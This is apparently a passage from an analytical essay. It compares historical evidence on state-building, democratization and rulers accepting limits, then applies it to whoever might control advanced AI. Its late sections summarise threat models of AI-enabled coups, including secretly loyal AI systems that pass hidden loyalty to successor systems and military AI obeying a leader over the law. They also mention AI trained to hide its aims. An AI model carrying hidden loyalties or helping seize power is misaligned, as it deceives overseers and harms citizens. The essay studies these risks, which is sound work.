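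A defender of the state-first argument can fairly reply that this leaves out time. In their argument, the autocrat first builds a capable state, and the country then democratizes and grows at 4 percent a year. If building the state took thirty years, the country would by then be about a quarter poorer than if it had democratized at the start and kept its weak state. It would catch up after another fifteen years and then become richer, so waiting could be worthwhile for people willing to wait forty-five years for the benefit.

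But the calculation assumes that the autocrat does build the state and the democracy builds nothing in the same thirty years. If the autocrat fails, the country falls further behind every year. Gjerløw, Knutsen and colleagues share Carothers's doubts about autocrats in *State-building prior to democratisation does not enhance economic development*. They add that the few autocrats who do build capable states, as in China, are very reluctant to give up power.

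Benin and Togo, neighbours in West Africa, come closer to a fair comparison. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) describes them as about equally undemocratic until 1990. Benin democratized between 1990 and 1992, though it had none of the historical land records that D'Arcy and Nistotskaya looked for, and its economy later did markedly better than Togo's. One pair of countries can't establish a rule, and the same paper suggests that democracy's effect on growth may vary by country, since elections can reassure investors or make them nervous.

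Gjerløw and colleagues looked for a rule in data on about 180 countries from 1789 to 2019. They used several methods because each has different weaknesses:

- For Denmark and Greece, they looked at the history in detail and used synthetic controls. A synthetic control is an imaginary comparison country, which researchers make by mixing the records of several real ones that resemble the country in question.
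- They tested whether the relationship between democracy and growth depended on how capable the state was.
- They matched countries that were alike in other respects but differed in the feature under test, such as whether a weak state was democratic.
- They sorted countries by the order in which they had built a state and democratized, and checked whether the order predicted growth.

This evidence gave little support to the state-first argument. If anything, democratization seemed good for growth, including in weak states. *Democracy, State Capacity, and Economic Growth* (Knutsen 2013) had already found a positive effect in sub-Saharan Africa, where weak states have been common. The likely reason is that rule-following officials may restrain a bad ruler in a capable state, while in a weak state voters may be the only ones who can.

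Alvarez, reviewing the book for the *Journal of Peace Research*, notes that the state-first story fits various national histories but that these don't add up to a general pattern. Failing to find a pattern doesn't prove that none exists, especially when many nineteenth-century growth figures are rough estimates.

Growth is a reasonable measure for testing the fear that early elections keep countries poor. It is not a test of Mansfield and Snyder's argument about war, because a country can grow well on average and still have a terrible civil war. Gjerløw and colleagues say plainly that their results do not cover war or the stability of democracy. Growth is also a poor measure of whether public services work, such as whether teachers show up.

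Even for growth, the result can depend on when researchers think democratization began. Boese and Eberhardt (2021) point out that it often starts with years or decades of liberalization, which may or may not end in democracy. Leaving out the countries where liberalization stalled can bias estimates of the economic effect. Those countries also matter to the sequencing debate, since a government that liberalizes cannot know in advance whether the result will be a stable democracy.

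A newer study does compare weak states with one another, and it reaches the opposite conclusion. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Democracy first?* (2025) describes an economic model of how societies try to limit the state while improving its administration. According to AlphaGalileo's *Democracy first?*, Professor Okazawa's team checked the model against data from 108 countries between 1900 and 2000. Among countries with historically poor bureaucracies, those with more experience of universal suffrage tended to have worse institutions today. Okazawa concludes that it may be important to build the nation before democracy.

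This is better evidence for the state-first argument than a comparison between Greece and Denmark, but it is still a correlation. Countries that gave everyone the vote early may have differed from the others in ways that also damaged their institutions. Suffrage is also an imperfect measure of democracy, since all adult Soviet citizens could vote but had no choice of candidates. Gjerløw and colleagues measured growth and Okazawa's team measured institutions, so both could be right, because early suffrage might leave a country with a worse bureaucracy without making it poorer.

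### Fair officials and control of territory

Democracy in a weak state could also collapse. Andersen and Doucette (2020) tested this in *State First?* with data on 119 countries from 1789 to 2015. They separated two features of the state, because people who say democracy needs a strong state may mean quite different things. One was bureaucratic quality, judged by how rigorously and impartially officials applied the law. The other was the share of its territory that the government effectively controls. They call this second feature state capacity, though the term usually has a much broader meaning.

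They considered eight versions of the state-first argument. For each feature, they asked whether it helped democracy survive and whether it helped democracy deepen, for example through freer elections and associations. They also asked whether it mattered what the state was like when the country first became democratic, or how it changed afterwards.

They estimated these figures by considering both features together. Each figure is for a move from the bottom of the scale to the top, a far larger change than most countries ever make.

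| | Bureaucratic quality | Control of territory |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of breakdown, by level at first democratization | 5.9 percentage points lower | 2.9 points lower, not significant |
| Yearly risk of breakdown, by change since then | 18.2 points lower | 0.2 points higher, not significant |
| Later gain in democracy (0–1 index), by level at first democratization | 0.30 higher | 0.09 higher, not significant |
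| Later gain in democracy (0–1 index), by change since then | 0.15 higher | 0.12 higher, not significant |

To take a more realistic case, if one country scored higher than another by a fifth of the bureaucratic quality scale when it first democratized, its annual risk of democratic breakdown was about 1.2 percentage points lower. Over a few decades, that difference could easily decide whether a democracy survives. Andersen and Doucette's explanation is that losing an election is less frightening if officials will treat the losers fairly. A party that expects the winners to take over the tax office and the police has more reason to call in the army.

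Control of territory seemed to help survival at first, but the effect shrank and lost statistical significance once Andersen and Doucette accounted for income and dependence on oil. This doesn't prove that control is useless, because the uncertainty range around the 2.9-point estimate includes both a benefit larger than that of good officials and a small harm. Most governments that hold free elections probably control nearly all of their territory, which leaves few cases to learn from. The result also doesn't show that tax offices don't matter, since a government can control every village and still be unable to collect taxes in any of them.

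Andersen and Doucette measured the state at the time of the first democratization, so later democracy could not have produced the earlier bureaucracy. They got similar results when they left out each region of the world in turn. But their ratings of officials come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that relies heavily on expert judgment. Experts who know that a democracy collapsed may rate its officials as worse than they were.

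The results for first democratization support part of the state-first argument. A country does better if its officials are already impartial when voting begins, as one would expect from Shefter's account of patronage. But later improvements also help, and their effect on survival is large. A country that did not build a good bureaucracy under an autocrat can still benefit from building one under an elected government, so it is less trapped than D'Arcy and Nistotskaya's theory implies. Andersen and Doucette leave to future research whether elected governments will actually build one, though the United States did so over about a century.

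Democratic survival is also a limited measure. Only democracies can break down, so the test leaves out countries for as long as they are autocracies. It can show that good officials help a democracy last, but not that a country which postpones elections will get good officials or ever hold the elections.

Andersen and Doucette also test elections rather than courts, since they deliberately left the rule of law out of their definition of democracy. An argument for delaying elections doesn't justify delaying legal limits. *Sequences of democracy and development* finds that countries tend to acquire the rule of law and universal suffrage early, while tax revenue tends to rise later. This order is only typical and doesn't show that one caused the other, but it is hardly what "consolidate first, constrain later" would predict.

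Merging the leading AI companies would extend one body's reach to many more systems, which is a little like controlling more territory, but it would not make the people in charge impartial. A project can hire on merit and apply the same rules to friends and opponents from its first day. A leader who hopes to use the project for personal power has the same reasons to avoid merit hiring and equal rules as Carothers's autocrats.

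## Do strong states later accept limits?

"Consolidate first, constrain later" relies on a promise that whoever gains control of the most powerful AI systems will accept limits afterwards, when refusing may be easy. William III kept such a promise after 1688, largely because Parliament controlled the money for his war. The third premise of the AI argument, that those who hold power will later accept limits, must be true even if they have become much stronger than anyone who might object.

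### When a promise is worth keeping

To illustrate the commitment problem, suppose that ruling without limits is worth 10 to a ruler and ruling within limits is worth 6. A ruler who refuses limits has a probability p of suffering a loss L, perhaps from a revolt or a coup. Refusing is then worth 10 − pL on average, so the ruler accepts limits only if pL is at least 4.

If L is 10, a successful revolt costs the ruler everything. The choice then depends on how likely a revolt is to succeed:

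| | Chance of losing power (p) | Value of refusing limits | Value of accepting limits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals still armed | 0.5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 6 | Accept |
| Rivals disarmed | 0.1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 6 | Refuse |

An honest ruler and a cynical one will both promise to accept limits while their rivals are armed, and both will intend to keep the promise because accepting limits is their best option. Once the rivals are disarmed, only a ruler who values the promise for its own sake will keep it, and nobody can be sure beforehand which kind of ruler they have.

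The ruler also has a reason to disarm the rivals. Doing so raises the best available outcome from 6 to 9, so it is worth spending up to 3 on soldiers, spies or bribes. A long period of consolidation gives the ruler time to disarm them.

Even a secure ruler might accept limits if it would lose little by doing so. A party that expects to keep winning elections might value ruling within limits at 9.5, in which case a p of 0.1 is enough to make it accept them. *Democratization Through Strength* (Democracy Paradox, 2022) quotes the political scientist Michael Miller making a similar argument, that democratization is most likely when it shifts power as little as possible. The shift can be small because the leaders are already weak or because they expect to stay strong.

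The risk p must also come from refusing limits. A ruler who is equally likely to be invaded with or without a parliament gains no safety by creating one.

People are less predictable than this arithmetic suggests. George Washington gave up command of a victorious army in 1783, when he might have tried to keep it. But a plan for controlling AI would be reckless if it worked only when the person in charge was as willing to give up power as Washington was.

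### China's early state

According to Fukuyama, China had a modern state about 1,800 years before Europe did. During centuries of war among rival kingdoms, the kingdom of Qin built a uniform, centralised government with officials chosen on merit, and in 221 BC it unified northern China. Fukuyama calls Qin "proto-totalitarian" because its rulers sought total control over the population but lacked the technology to achieve it. The Han dynasty that followed softened Qin's harshness with Confucian ethics and kept the idea of an educated bureaucracy.

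Under Confucian teaching, an emperor had a duty to govern well, and brave officials told him when he was failing, but no court or parliament could make him change course. In *The Origins of Political Order*, Fukuyama calls this the "bad emperor" problem. The lack of limits that lets a wise emperor do a great deal of good also leaves nobody able to stop a foolish successor.

The Wanli emperor of the Ming dynasty is a well-known example of a ruler whose officials could not make him do his job. From the late 1580s until his death in 1620, he largely refused to meet his ministers and left many government posts empty. He did yield to pressure from his officials in one long argument, over which of his sons should succeed him.

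Chinese emperors were often in danger. The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, fifteen years after unifying the country, and rebels or invaders ended several later dynasties. But the victors usually wanted the throne for themselves, and they took over the bureaucracy along with it. Setting up a parliament would probably not have made an emperor any safer from them, so the danger gave him little reason to share power.

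The lack of limits did not keep the Chinese state strong either. Yuhua Wang documents a rise and a long decline in China's state capacity. Wang attributes both to the civil service examinations, rather than to war or economic development, and argues that the examinations turned an elite with broad interests into one with narrow interests. People who accept an unlimited state because it is competent may eventually lose the competence too.

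### Why some rulers needed consent

In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), the political scientist David Stasavage offers an explanation of why Chinese emperors had so little need to bargain. He uses "early democracy" for a system in which a ruler governs jointly with a council or assembly that the ruler does not control. Europeans did not invent this system. French missionaries found councils with broad participation, including by women, among the Huron of North America. In 1519 the Spanish conqueror Hernán Cortés compared the government of Tlaxcala, in Mexico, to those of Venice and Genoa because it had no single supreme ruler.

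Stasavage thinks early democracy was likelier under three conditions:

- The society was small enough for people to attend councils regularly.
- The ruler did not know how much people were producing, and needed their help to set a tax they could bear.
- The ruler needed the people more than they needed the ruler, perhaps because he wanted soldiers and they could easily move away.

A bureaucracy changes the second and third conditions. An official who can survey a field and judge its soil can estimate the harvest without asking a council of farmers. Song emperors in medieval China had such officials and recruited them by examination. Belonging to the Chinese elite increasingly meant working for the state. In Western Europe, kings had given away land in return for military service, which created nobles with their own base of power.

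The Song government in 1086 and the Abbasid caliphs of Iraq in 850 collected more than ten times as large a share of their economies in revenue as the kings of England and France did around 1300. Philip the Fair of France, famous for centralising his government, had a permanent central staff of only a few dozen. He had to negotiate with one local group after another to raise money.

These figures also put Boucoyannis's argument about England in context. English kings were stronger than French ones, which helped them compel the barons to attend Parliament. But they were weak compared with a Song emperor, and they still needed the barons' help after the barons arrived. This middling strength may have allowed Parliament to survive.

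The Middle East is a useful comparison because the same group of rulers changed how it governed. Leaders in Arabia before Islam consulted their followers because they had no bureaucracy or permanent army, and unhappy followers could leave. In the seventh century, the Arab conquerors of Iraq took over a working tax bureaucracy from the defeated Sasanian Empire. Caliphs could then govern with little consultation, despite protests, and their office became hereditary. Stasavage points out that the Sasanians had built this bureaucracy only recently, and that conquerors who came a century earlier would not have found one. But the conquest also created an empire thousands of miles across, which made face-to-face councils impractical, so the bureaucracy may be only part of the reason consultation declined.

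Stasavage and Fukuyama agree that the order of institutions matters, but Fukuyama worries that if elections come first, parties will fill the government with their supporters, while Stasavage worries that if the bureaucracy comes first, the ruler will not need anyone's consent. Where people already share in governing, they can build the bureaucracy with the ruler, and it is then more likely to work alongside democracy than to replace it. Both dangers seem real, but the second is harder to correct because a government that needs nobody's consent can ignore calls for reform.

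### Old states outside Europe

China might be a special case, but *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood* (Hariri, 2012) found that among 111 countries outside Europe, those with older states tend to be less democratic today.

Hariri measured a country's early experience of statehood with an index that scores each half-century from AD 1 to 1500. Each score is the product of three numbers, which reflect whether there was a government above the level of a tribe, whether it was local or foreign, and how much of the country's present territory it ruled. For example, a half-century under a foreign empire that held a third of the territory would score 1 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375. The index adds up the scores, giving less weight to the distant past. China gets 0.91 and the United States gets zero.

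Hariri then compared the index with each country's average score for democracy between 1991 and 2007, on a scale from −10 to 10. A country with China's early history would typically score about 5 points lower than one with the early history of the United States. Early statehood accounted for about a tenth of the variation in scores among countries. The pattern held when Hariri left out Africa and the Middle East, and when he left out the Americas.

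Autocracies may have been better at surviving, in which case autocracy would explain the old states rather than the reverse. To address this, Hariri used the date when people in each place began farming. Early farmers tended to develop states early, and the politics of later kingdoms could hardly have caused farming that began thousands of years ago. This method put the difference between China's history and that of the United States at 8.7 points. It assumes that early farming affects modern democracy only through early states. That is hard to prove because farming changed almost everything about how people lived, though the estimate held up when Hariri accounted for climate, soil and terrain.

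Hariri attributes this pattern to colonialism, which makes it weaker evidence against the third premise than it first appears. Old states such as Japan and Ethiopia often kept Europeans out. When Europeans did conquer an old state, they tended to rule through its existing authorities, which strengthened those authorities. Europeans were more likely to settle in large numbers in places without a state, and they brought representative institutions with them. Those institutions were far from democratic, and the settlers often excluded the people they enslaved or whose land they took. Once Hariri accounted for colonization and settlement, the link between old states and autocracy disappeared.

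The study counts against the hope that a state will acquire limits by itself, given enough time. Some countries in the sample had been states for well over a thousand years. If having a state did gradually push a country towards representative government, that push was too weak outside Europe to make up for the lack of European influence. The study does not show, however, that strong rulers refuse limits because they are strong.

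Japan is one of the exceptions, an old and capable state with a firmly democratic government. It copied elected parliaments from the West in the late nineteenth century, but accepted its present limits only after it lost the Second World War and got a new constitution from the American occupiers.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan is the best evidence that a strong ruler can accept limits without such a defeat. The Kuomintang (KMT), the party that lost the Chinese civil war, ruled the island under martial law from 1949 to 1987 while building a capable state and a fast-growing economy. Voters chose the whole legislature in 1992 and the president in 1996, and the KMT won both elections. It handed over power after losing the presidency in 2000.

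In June 1987, after weeks of mass protests against South Korea's military-backed government, President Chun Doo-hwan's chosen successor, Roh Tae-woo, agreed to a direct presidential election. Roh won that December with about 37 percent of the vote because the two main opposition leaders both ran and split the rest.

Slater and Wong (2012) explain in *Conceding and Thriving* how accepting limits could be in a ruling party's interest. A party can compete in free elections and win, whereas a military government that allows them normally has to leave office. Slater and Wong (2013) write in *The Strength to Concede* that such parties exist to go on ruling, not necessarily to remain authoritarian.

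Their explanation has three parts:

1. The party is strong enough to expect victory. It has usually worked for decades with a capable bureaucracy, can take credit for economic growth, and faces a weaker opposition. Growth has also produced a moderate middle class that is wary of untested parties.
2. The party gets a clear warning that its best days are over. The warning may be a poor election result, an economic crisis, protests that question its right to rule, or pressure from a foreign patron.
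3. Its leaders decide that reform offers a more lasting way to keep power than repression does.

Slater and Wong use the term "bittersweet spot" for the moment when a party is still strong but has begun to decline. Leaders of a party at its peak see no need to change. If they wait too long, they can expect to lose a free election and perhaps to face revenge, so they may prefer to fight. The National Party in South Africa held on to power so long that it was effectively obsolete once the system opened.

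Confidence isn't enough to make a party accept limits. Suppose it values ruling within limits at 9.5 and ruling without them at 10. It will refuse limits even if it has no chance of losing power. The warning matters because it lowers the expected value of refusing.

Both governments had plenty of warning. The KMT and South Korea's ruling party had each begun to lose ground in elections in the early 1980s, despite repression and electoral districts drawn in their favour. According to Inside Story, civic groups were also pressing the KMT to reform, Taiwanese nationalists were gaining support, and the Cold War was ending. South Korea's protests drew in several social classes, so the government found it harder to set one against another. The United States urged Chun not to use the army, and Seoul was due to host the Olympics in 1988. Both governments depended on the United States for defence,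 so neither could ignore it.

South Korea fits the idea of democratization through strength less well than Taiwan does. Roh conceded while crowds were protesting in the streets, and almost two-thirds of voters wanted someone else. The government may have acted more from fear than from confidence.

The parties also kept some of their old advantages. Slater and Wong expect a party to concede most readily when it can still win by a huge margin, partly because the electoral map still favours it. Denney (2013) argued in *The Strength to Concede in Developmental Asia* that authoritarianism lingered in South Korea a quarter of a century after the transition. A party that chooses when to accept limits may also be able to choose limits that constrain it fairly little.

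Even so, the limits became much firmer with time. In 1996 South Korean courts convicted former presidents Chun and Roh over their seizure of power and the killing of protesters in 1980. When President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law in December 2024, members of the National Assembly climbed fences to reach the chamber and voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

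Defenders of "consolidate first, constrain later" can fairly cite both countries, since each had a capable state under an authoritarian government and later became a democracy that can remove its leaders. But the change took decades, and a great many people went to prison or died under martial law in the meantime. The convictions of Chun and Roh were just, but autocrats elsewhere may conclude from them that giving up power is dangerous.

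### Why Singapore and China did not follow

On this theory, Singapore should have been next. In 2012 Slater and Wong thought its ruling People's Action Party (PAP) was ideally placed to open up the political system because it had just suffered an unexpected but mild setback. It had won 60 percent of the vote in the 2011 election, a poor result by its standards, but still took 81 of the 87 elected seats. They wondered whether such a mild setback would be enough to prompt the party to open up.

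Singapore is probably the most capable of the states that might have followed Taiwan in accepting limits, and its government has had the least need to. The People's Action Party lost only six seats in 2011, and it won again in 2015, 2020 and 2025 with between 61 and 70 percent of the vote, under rules that still favour it. It has had hardly any reason to fear refusing limits.

Malaysia's ruling party, the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO), had an opportunity to accept limits on its power during the Asian financial crisis of 1998. Slater and Wong think it missed the opportunity because the warning was ambiguous and its leader, Mahathir Mohamad, was especially ready to use coercion. UMNO stayed in power until 2018, when voters replaced it with an opposition coalition led by Mahathir, who had changed sides.

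China's Communist Party allows no competitive national elections, so it has no clear way to tell when its popularity has peaked and little basis for confidence that it would win a free vote. When protesters filled Tiananmen Square in 1989, it sent in the army. In 2012 Slater and Wong suggested that the party might be more likely to concede as it grew stronger than if it fell into crisis. China has since become far richer and more powerful, but in 2018 its legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, as the sitting president wanted.

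Slater and Wong's later book, *From Development to Democracy* (2022), treats authoritarian strength as necessary but not sufficient for this route to democracy. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to use in advance, because whether or not a strong party concedes, one can explain the outcome afterward by how clear the warning was. Slater and Wong do name signs to look for, such as falling votes, so the theory has some content. But the financial crisis of 1997–98 struck both Indonesia and Malaysia, and only Indonesia's ruling party gave way. An observer at the time would have had trouble predicting this.

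### Rulers who gave up power by mistake

Taiwan is a striking case, but it might be rare. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined every democratization since 1800 to find out how often rulers chose to give up or share power.

It isn't obvious what counts as a transition to democracy. Haggard and Kaufman (2016), in *Democratization During the Third Wave*, compared two respected datasets and found that only 55.4 percent of the transitions in one were also in the other. Treisman therefore used eight definitions. Some required a large move towards democracy within three years, others required a country to cross a threshold, such as holding free elections in which at least half of all men could vote, and the rest required both. Together they produced 316 episodes, or 270 after excluding 46 that did not match any identifiable reform.

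For each episode, Treisman wrote a summary from histories, newspapers, diaries, diplomatic cables and memoirs. The summaries total more than 2,300 pages. He then judged whether the ruler had made a mistake that helped bring about democracy, and rated his confidence from "very probably no" to "very probably yes". An action counted as a mistake if another feasible action would have given the regime a better chance of survival, so a sensible gamble that failed did not count.

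The cases fall into three routes to democracy. In deliberate cases, the ruler announced reforms before losing power and had made no significant mistake. In unavoidable cases, the ruler had also made no significant mistake but lost power before announcing reforms. In the remaining cases, at least one mistake "probably" or "very probably" contributed to the transition.

On average across the eight definitions, 74 percent of democratizations followed a mistake, 23 percent were deliberate and 3 percent were unavoidable. The share that followed a mistake ranged from 67 to 85 percent depending on the definition, so the disagreement about what to count does not affect the main result much. Treisman sorted the mistakes into ten kinds, and many rulers made several of them:

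| Mistake | Average share of democratizations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26% | Paraguay's Alfredo Stroessner groomed a son whom the officers distrusted |
| Violence that backfired | 22% | Police in Bangladesh shot students in 1990 and set off nationwide protests |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% | Chile's Augusto Pinochet held a plebiscite in 1988, sure of winning |
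| Failure at home, such as economic mismanagement | 18% | Haiti's Jean-Claude Duvalier televised a lavish ball to a hungry country |
| Failure abroad | 17% | Argentina's Leopoldo Galtieri invaded the Falklands |
| Splitting civilian supporters | 15% | Argentina's Juan Perón picked a fight with the Church |
| Refusing a timely concession | 13% | France's Louis-Philippe vetoed mild reforms in 1848 |
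| Failing to repress or watch opponents | 12% | Some rulers went on holiday as unrest spread |
| Conceding too much | 10% | Mikhail Gorbachev meant to revive the Communist Party |
| Choosing a leader who then undermined the regime | 8% | Spain's Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as successor |

Even in the 23 percent of cases that were deliberate, few rulers simply decided to accept limits. Treisman found that the five main theories of why rulers choose democracy, such as to prevent a revolution or to compromise with a rival group, explained only about a third of these cases. In the rest, rulers had other reasons, including foreign occupation and international pressure.

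Anyone who loses power can look foolish in hindsight, so Treisman's figure for mistakes may be somewhat high. He tried to guard against this by marking doubtful cases as unclear. A research assistant who judged 14 episodes without seeing his results found mistakes in 12, the same number as Treisman, but both used the same sources and definitions. About a third of the rulers who erred made only one mistake, so a stricter judge might exclude some of them.

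The category also includes cases where people did choose democracy, but only after someone else's mistake. Franco meant the dictatorship to outlive him, but the king and prime minister who followed chose to dismantle it. In such cases a successor accepts the limits that the first ruler never accepted. A defender of the third premise could find some support here, but only if the ruler eventually dies and has misjudged what his successor will do.

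Treisman agrees that a ruler who democratizes because he expects to win is making no mistake. But he lists Taiwan's Lee Teng-hui, the KMT president during most of the reforms, among leaders who undermined the system their colleagues had trusted them to preserve. Furious KMT veterans expelled Lee from the party after he left office. Treisman's online appendix records two episodes in Taiwan. The opening of 1986–87, under Lee's predecessor Chiang Ching-kuo, meets only one of the eight definitions, while the 1992 change under Lee meets all of them.

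The disagreement partly depends on who counts as the ruler. Slater and Wong say a party's top leaders must see an advantage in reform, but most of its members need not. So Chiang and Lee may have made a shrewd choice that their colleagues saw as betrayal. Accounts of Indonesia differ in a similar way. Slater and Wong credit President B. J. Habibie with a concession that kept the ruling party, Golkar, at the centre of politics, while Treisman says his reforms undermined the Golkar bosses. Either way, a plan that needed the whole ruling group to keep its promise would have failed in Taiwan, where much of the group did not want to keep it.

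Treisman studied only cases in which a country democratized. His figures therefore don't measure how likely a strong state is to accept limits, because they leave out every ruler who successfully refused them. Including those rulers would make voluntary limits look even rarer.

A regime's collapse does not always bring limits either. China appears once in Treisman's list, for the revolution of 1911–12 that ended two thousand years of imperial rule. By 1914 the new republic's president, Yuan Shikai, had dissolved its parliament, and in December 1915 he proclaimed himself emperor.

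A ruler's mistake matters only if someone can take advantage of it. Galtieri's invasion of the Falklands brought him down because Britain sent a fleet and the Argentine military then turned against him. After Pinochet lost his plebiscite, he demanded emergency powers, by other officers' accounts, and the rest of the junta refused. Rivals and colleagues like these keep p high in the worked example. A ruler who no longer needed the officers and faced no foreign navy could have made the same mistakes and stayed in power.

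## Would an AI monopoly face the pressures that constrained states?

The fourth premise of the AI argument is that control of AI resembles state power in the relevant ways. Rulers accepted limits mostly because they needed other people, who could refuse to help. Kings needed money from landowners, generals needed soldiers who would shoot, and every government needed clerks. If whoever controlled the most capable AI didn't need these people, the history of states would be a poor guide to how that person or group would behave.

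*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which people keep a government working for them. They can act deliberately, for example by voting, and they also have influence because the government can't run without their work, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more than elections to keep governments working for people, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

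| What rulers needed | The hold it gave other people | What highly capable AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Taxpayers could hide income or demand a say in return | Most revenue could come from AI |
| Soldiers | They could desert, mutiny or refuse to fire | Robots and drones could replace them |
| Workers | They could strike, leave or riot | AI and robots could do their jobs |
| Obedient officials | They could stall, leak or resign | AI could run the offices |
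| Defence against armed rivals | Rulers had to bargain for money and men | AI could supply the weapons and the forces |

The last column describes AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, and nobody has built that yet. A controller would probably stop needing some of these people long before others.

### Taxes and the example of oil states

Some governments need little tax from their citizens because they get most of their income from a resource such as oil. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could put governments and companies in the same position. In their account, the powerful invest in ordinary people because they get taxes or profits in return and because ordinary people can threaten their hold on power. A government that got most of its income from AI would have less reason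 to pay for schools, because it would not need educated taxpayers.

Some rentier states can treat their people much better than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 per person, and each was under a single autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine take these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think autocrats with oil build welfare states when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would last in a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

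Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and has remained democratic and well governed. It already had a stable democracy and honest, capable officials when it found the oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Oil is only an analogy for AI, but this evidence favours having the limits in place before the money arrives.

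*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the comparison with oil states is mistaken. The comparison draws on the economist Hazem Beblawi, who counted a country as a rentier state only if the income came from abroad and a small share of the population was involved in earning it. A government that taxed domestic AI companies would still need the owners to keep the systems running and pay their taxes. If the owners shut down production, the government would lose revenue, as it does now when workers strike.

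This reply is good for a country with many AI owners but much weaker for a monopoly. A government whose project had the world's best AI would own its source of income, as the Gulf states own their oil. The project might employ very few people, and it could sell its services worldwide. The country could well be a rentier state by Beblawi's test. Goldstein and Salib themselves say that democratic politics might be extremely different if the government owned a single dominant system.

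### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

South Korea's lawmakers were able to vote down martial law in 2024 partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively, as the Constitutional Court later acknowledged. Robots that put the president's orders first might have cleared the chamber.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a leader could replace such people. Military AI systems might be instructed to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. During a war scare, the government could rush to deploy them before anyone had settled that rule. It would not have to automate its whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

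Control might rest with the head of an AI company rather than the president. That person could train the company's systems to be secretly loyal, and the systems could pass this loyalty on to the successors they build, including ones the army later buys. Researchers have already trained AI systems to hide their aims, though in 2025 Forethought described this deception as basic and easy to discover. Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

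Weapons have changed who matters in politics before. In the ancient world, bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and *The Intelligence Curse* reports that power then became less centralised and economic inequality fell. Robot armies might reverse that change, since one person could command many of them.

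Rulers have similar reasons to replace their officials. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if the government can control them, would not take bribes, build up power of their own or defy orders out of personal conviction. Most people would welcome an end to bribery, but officials with personal convictions have often been the ones who stopped a ruler from breaking the law.

Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened conscript. But this safeguard depends on who controls the training. A king could not change his officers' consciences, whereas someone with sole control of the AI systems might be able to retrain them all to obey.

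### Workers and voters

For over a century, about 60 percent of American national output has gone to labour, so employers and governments have had to take some account of workers. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, credits the welfare state largely to fear of socialist revolution after industrialisation disrupted older ways of life. Carvalho fears that AI and robots could end the mutual dependence of capital and labour. Elites would then have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, and little reason to pay for a basic income. Carvalho considers this unlikely but catastrophic.

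Goldstein and Salib expect voters to keep the economy serving ordinary people. If AI put most people out of work, most voters would want the government to tax AI and share out the proceeds. People would then still be the economy's main customers, so companies would go on making what people wanted.

Wages might also hold up better than pessimists expect. A lawyer who types faster than anyone else still hires a typist, because typing would take time away from better-paid work. Similarly, AI that is better than people at everything may leave them plenty to do if its time is valuable enough. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this argument fails if AI runs out of valuable work, or if it competes with people for things they need to live, such as energy.

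They also use selectorate theory, which explains leaders' behavior by whom they must please to stay in office. An autocrat can buy off a few generals, but an elected leader needs the support of roughly half the voters, and roads and schools are usually a cheaper way to please that many people than private gifts. They argue that even if one private company owned all the AI, the majority could easily vote to tax it heavily or seize it.

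Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in that remedy because citizens who lived on a share of AI income would depend on the government, which now depends on them for money. If voters seized the only AI company, the government would also gain the monopoly that makes the comparison with oil states most worrying.

The disagreement is largely about whether elections would still bind a government that no longer needed its citizens. A president who loses an election leaves because judges, officials and soldiers would stop obeying one who tried to stay. If AI systems did those jobs and took instructions from the president, the majority would have less power to enforce its decision.

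Goldstein and Salib concede part of this. They draw on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which the rich give the poor the vote to avoid a revolt, because a promise of higher taxes on the rich would be too easy to break later. If the chance of a revolt fell to zero, the rich would have no special reason to offer the vote. This case corresponds to a ruler whose p has fallen to zero in the worked example of the commitment problem.

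They doubt that the chance would fall so far, because ordinary people might also gain powerful new weapons, and AI agents with goals of their own might demand concessions from rulers. Neither possibility is very reassuring. Bostrom wants stronger policing because ordinary people might get such weapons, and a bargain with AI agents might protect only the agents.

### Chips, electricity and allies

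Whoever controlled a powerful AI would still need physical resources. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and their makers rely on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. According to Carvalho, the graphics chips alone for Colossus, a supercomputer owned by Elon Musk's xAI, cost three to four billion dollars. Drago and Laine expect land, energy and factories to keep their value after AI has replaced most workers, so their owners would keep some bargaining power.

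Chipmakers and allied governments might therefore act as the barons did in medieval England, demanding inspections or votes in return for supplies. Ordinary people might later benefit from limits that a few powerful suppliers had won for themselves. But this pressure works more slowly than an army's desertion, which takes effect the same day, because a data centre keeps running for years after its last delivery of chips. A controller who expected trouble could also stockpile chips or build factories at home.

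Armed rivals abroad would not necessarily restrain a government that controlled AI. European kings who feared their neighbours had to ask assemblies for money. A government that feared a rival's AI might instead hurry to automate its own army and administration, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. South Korea and Taiwan needed American protection when they democratised, but the country with the strongest AI might not need protection from any other country.

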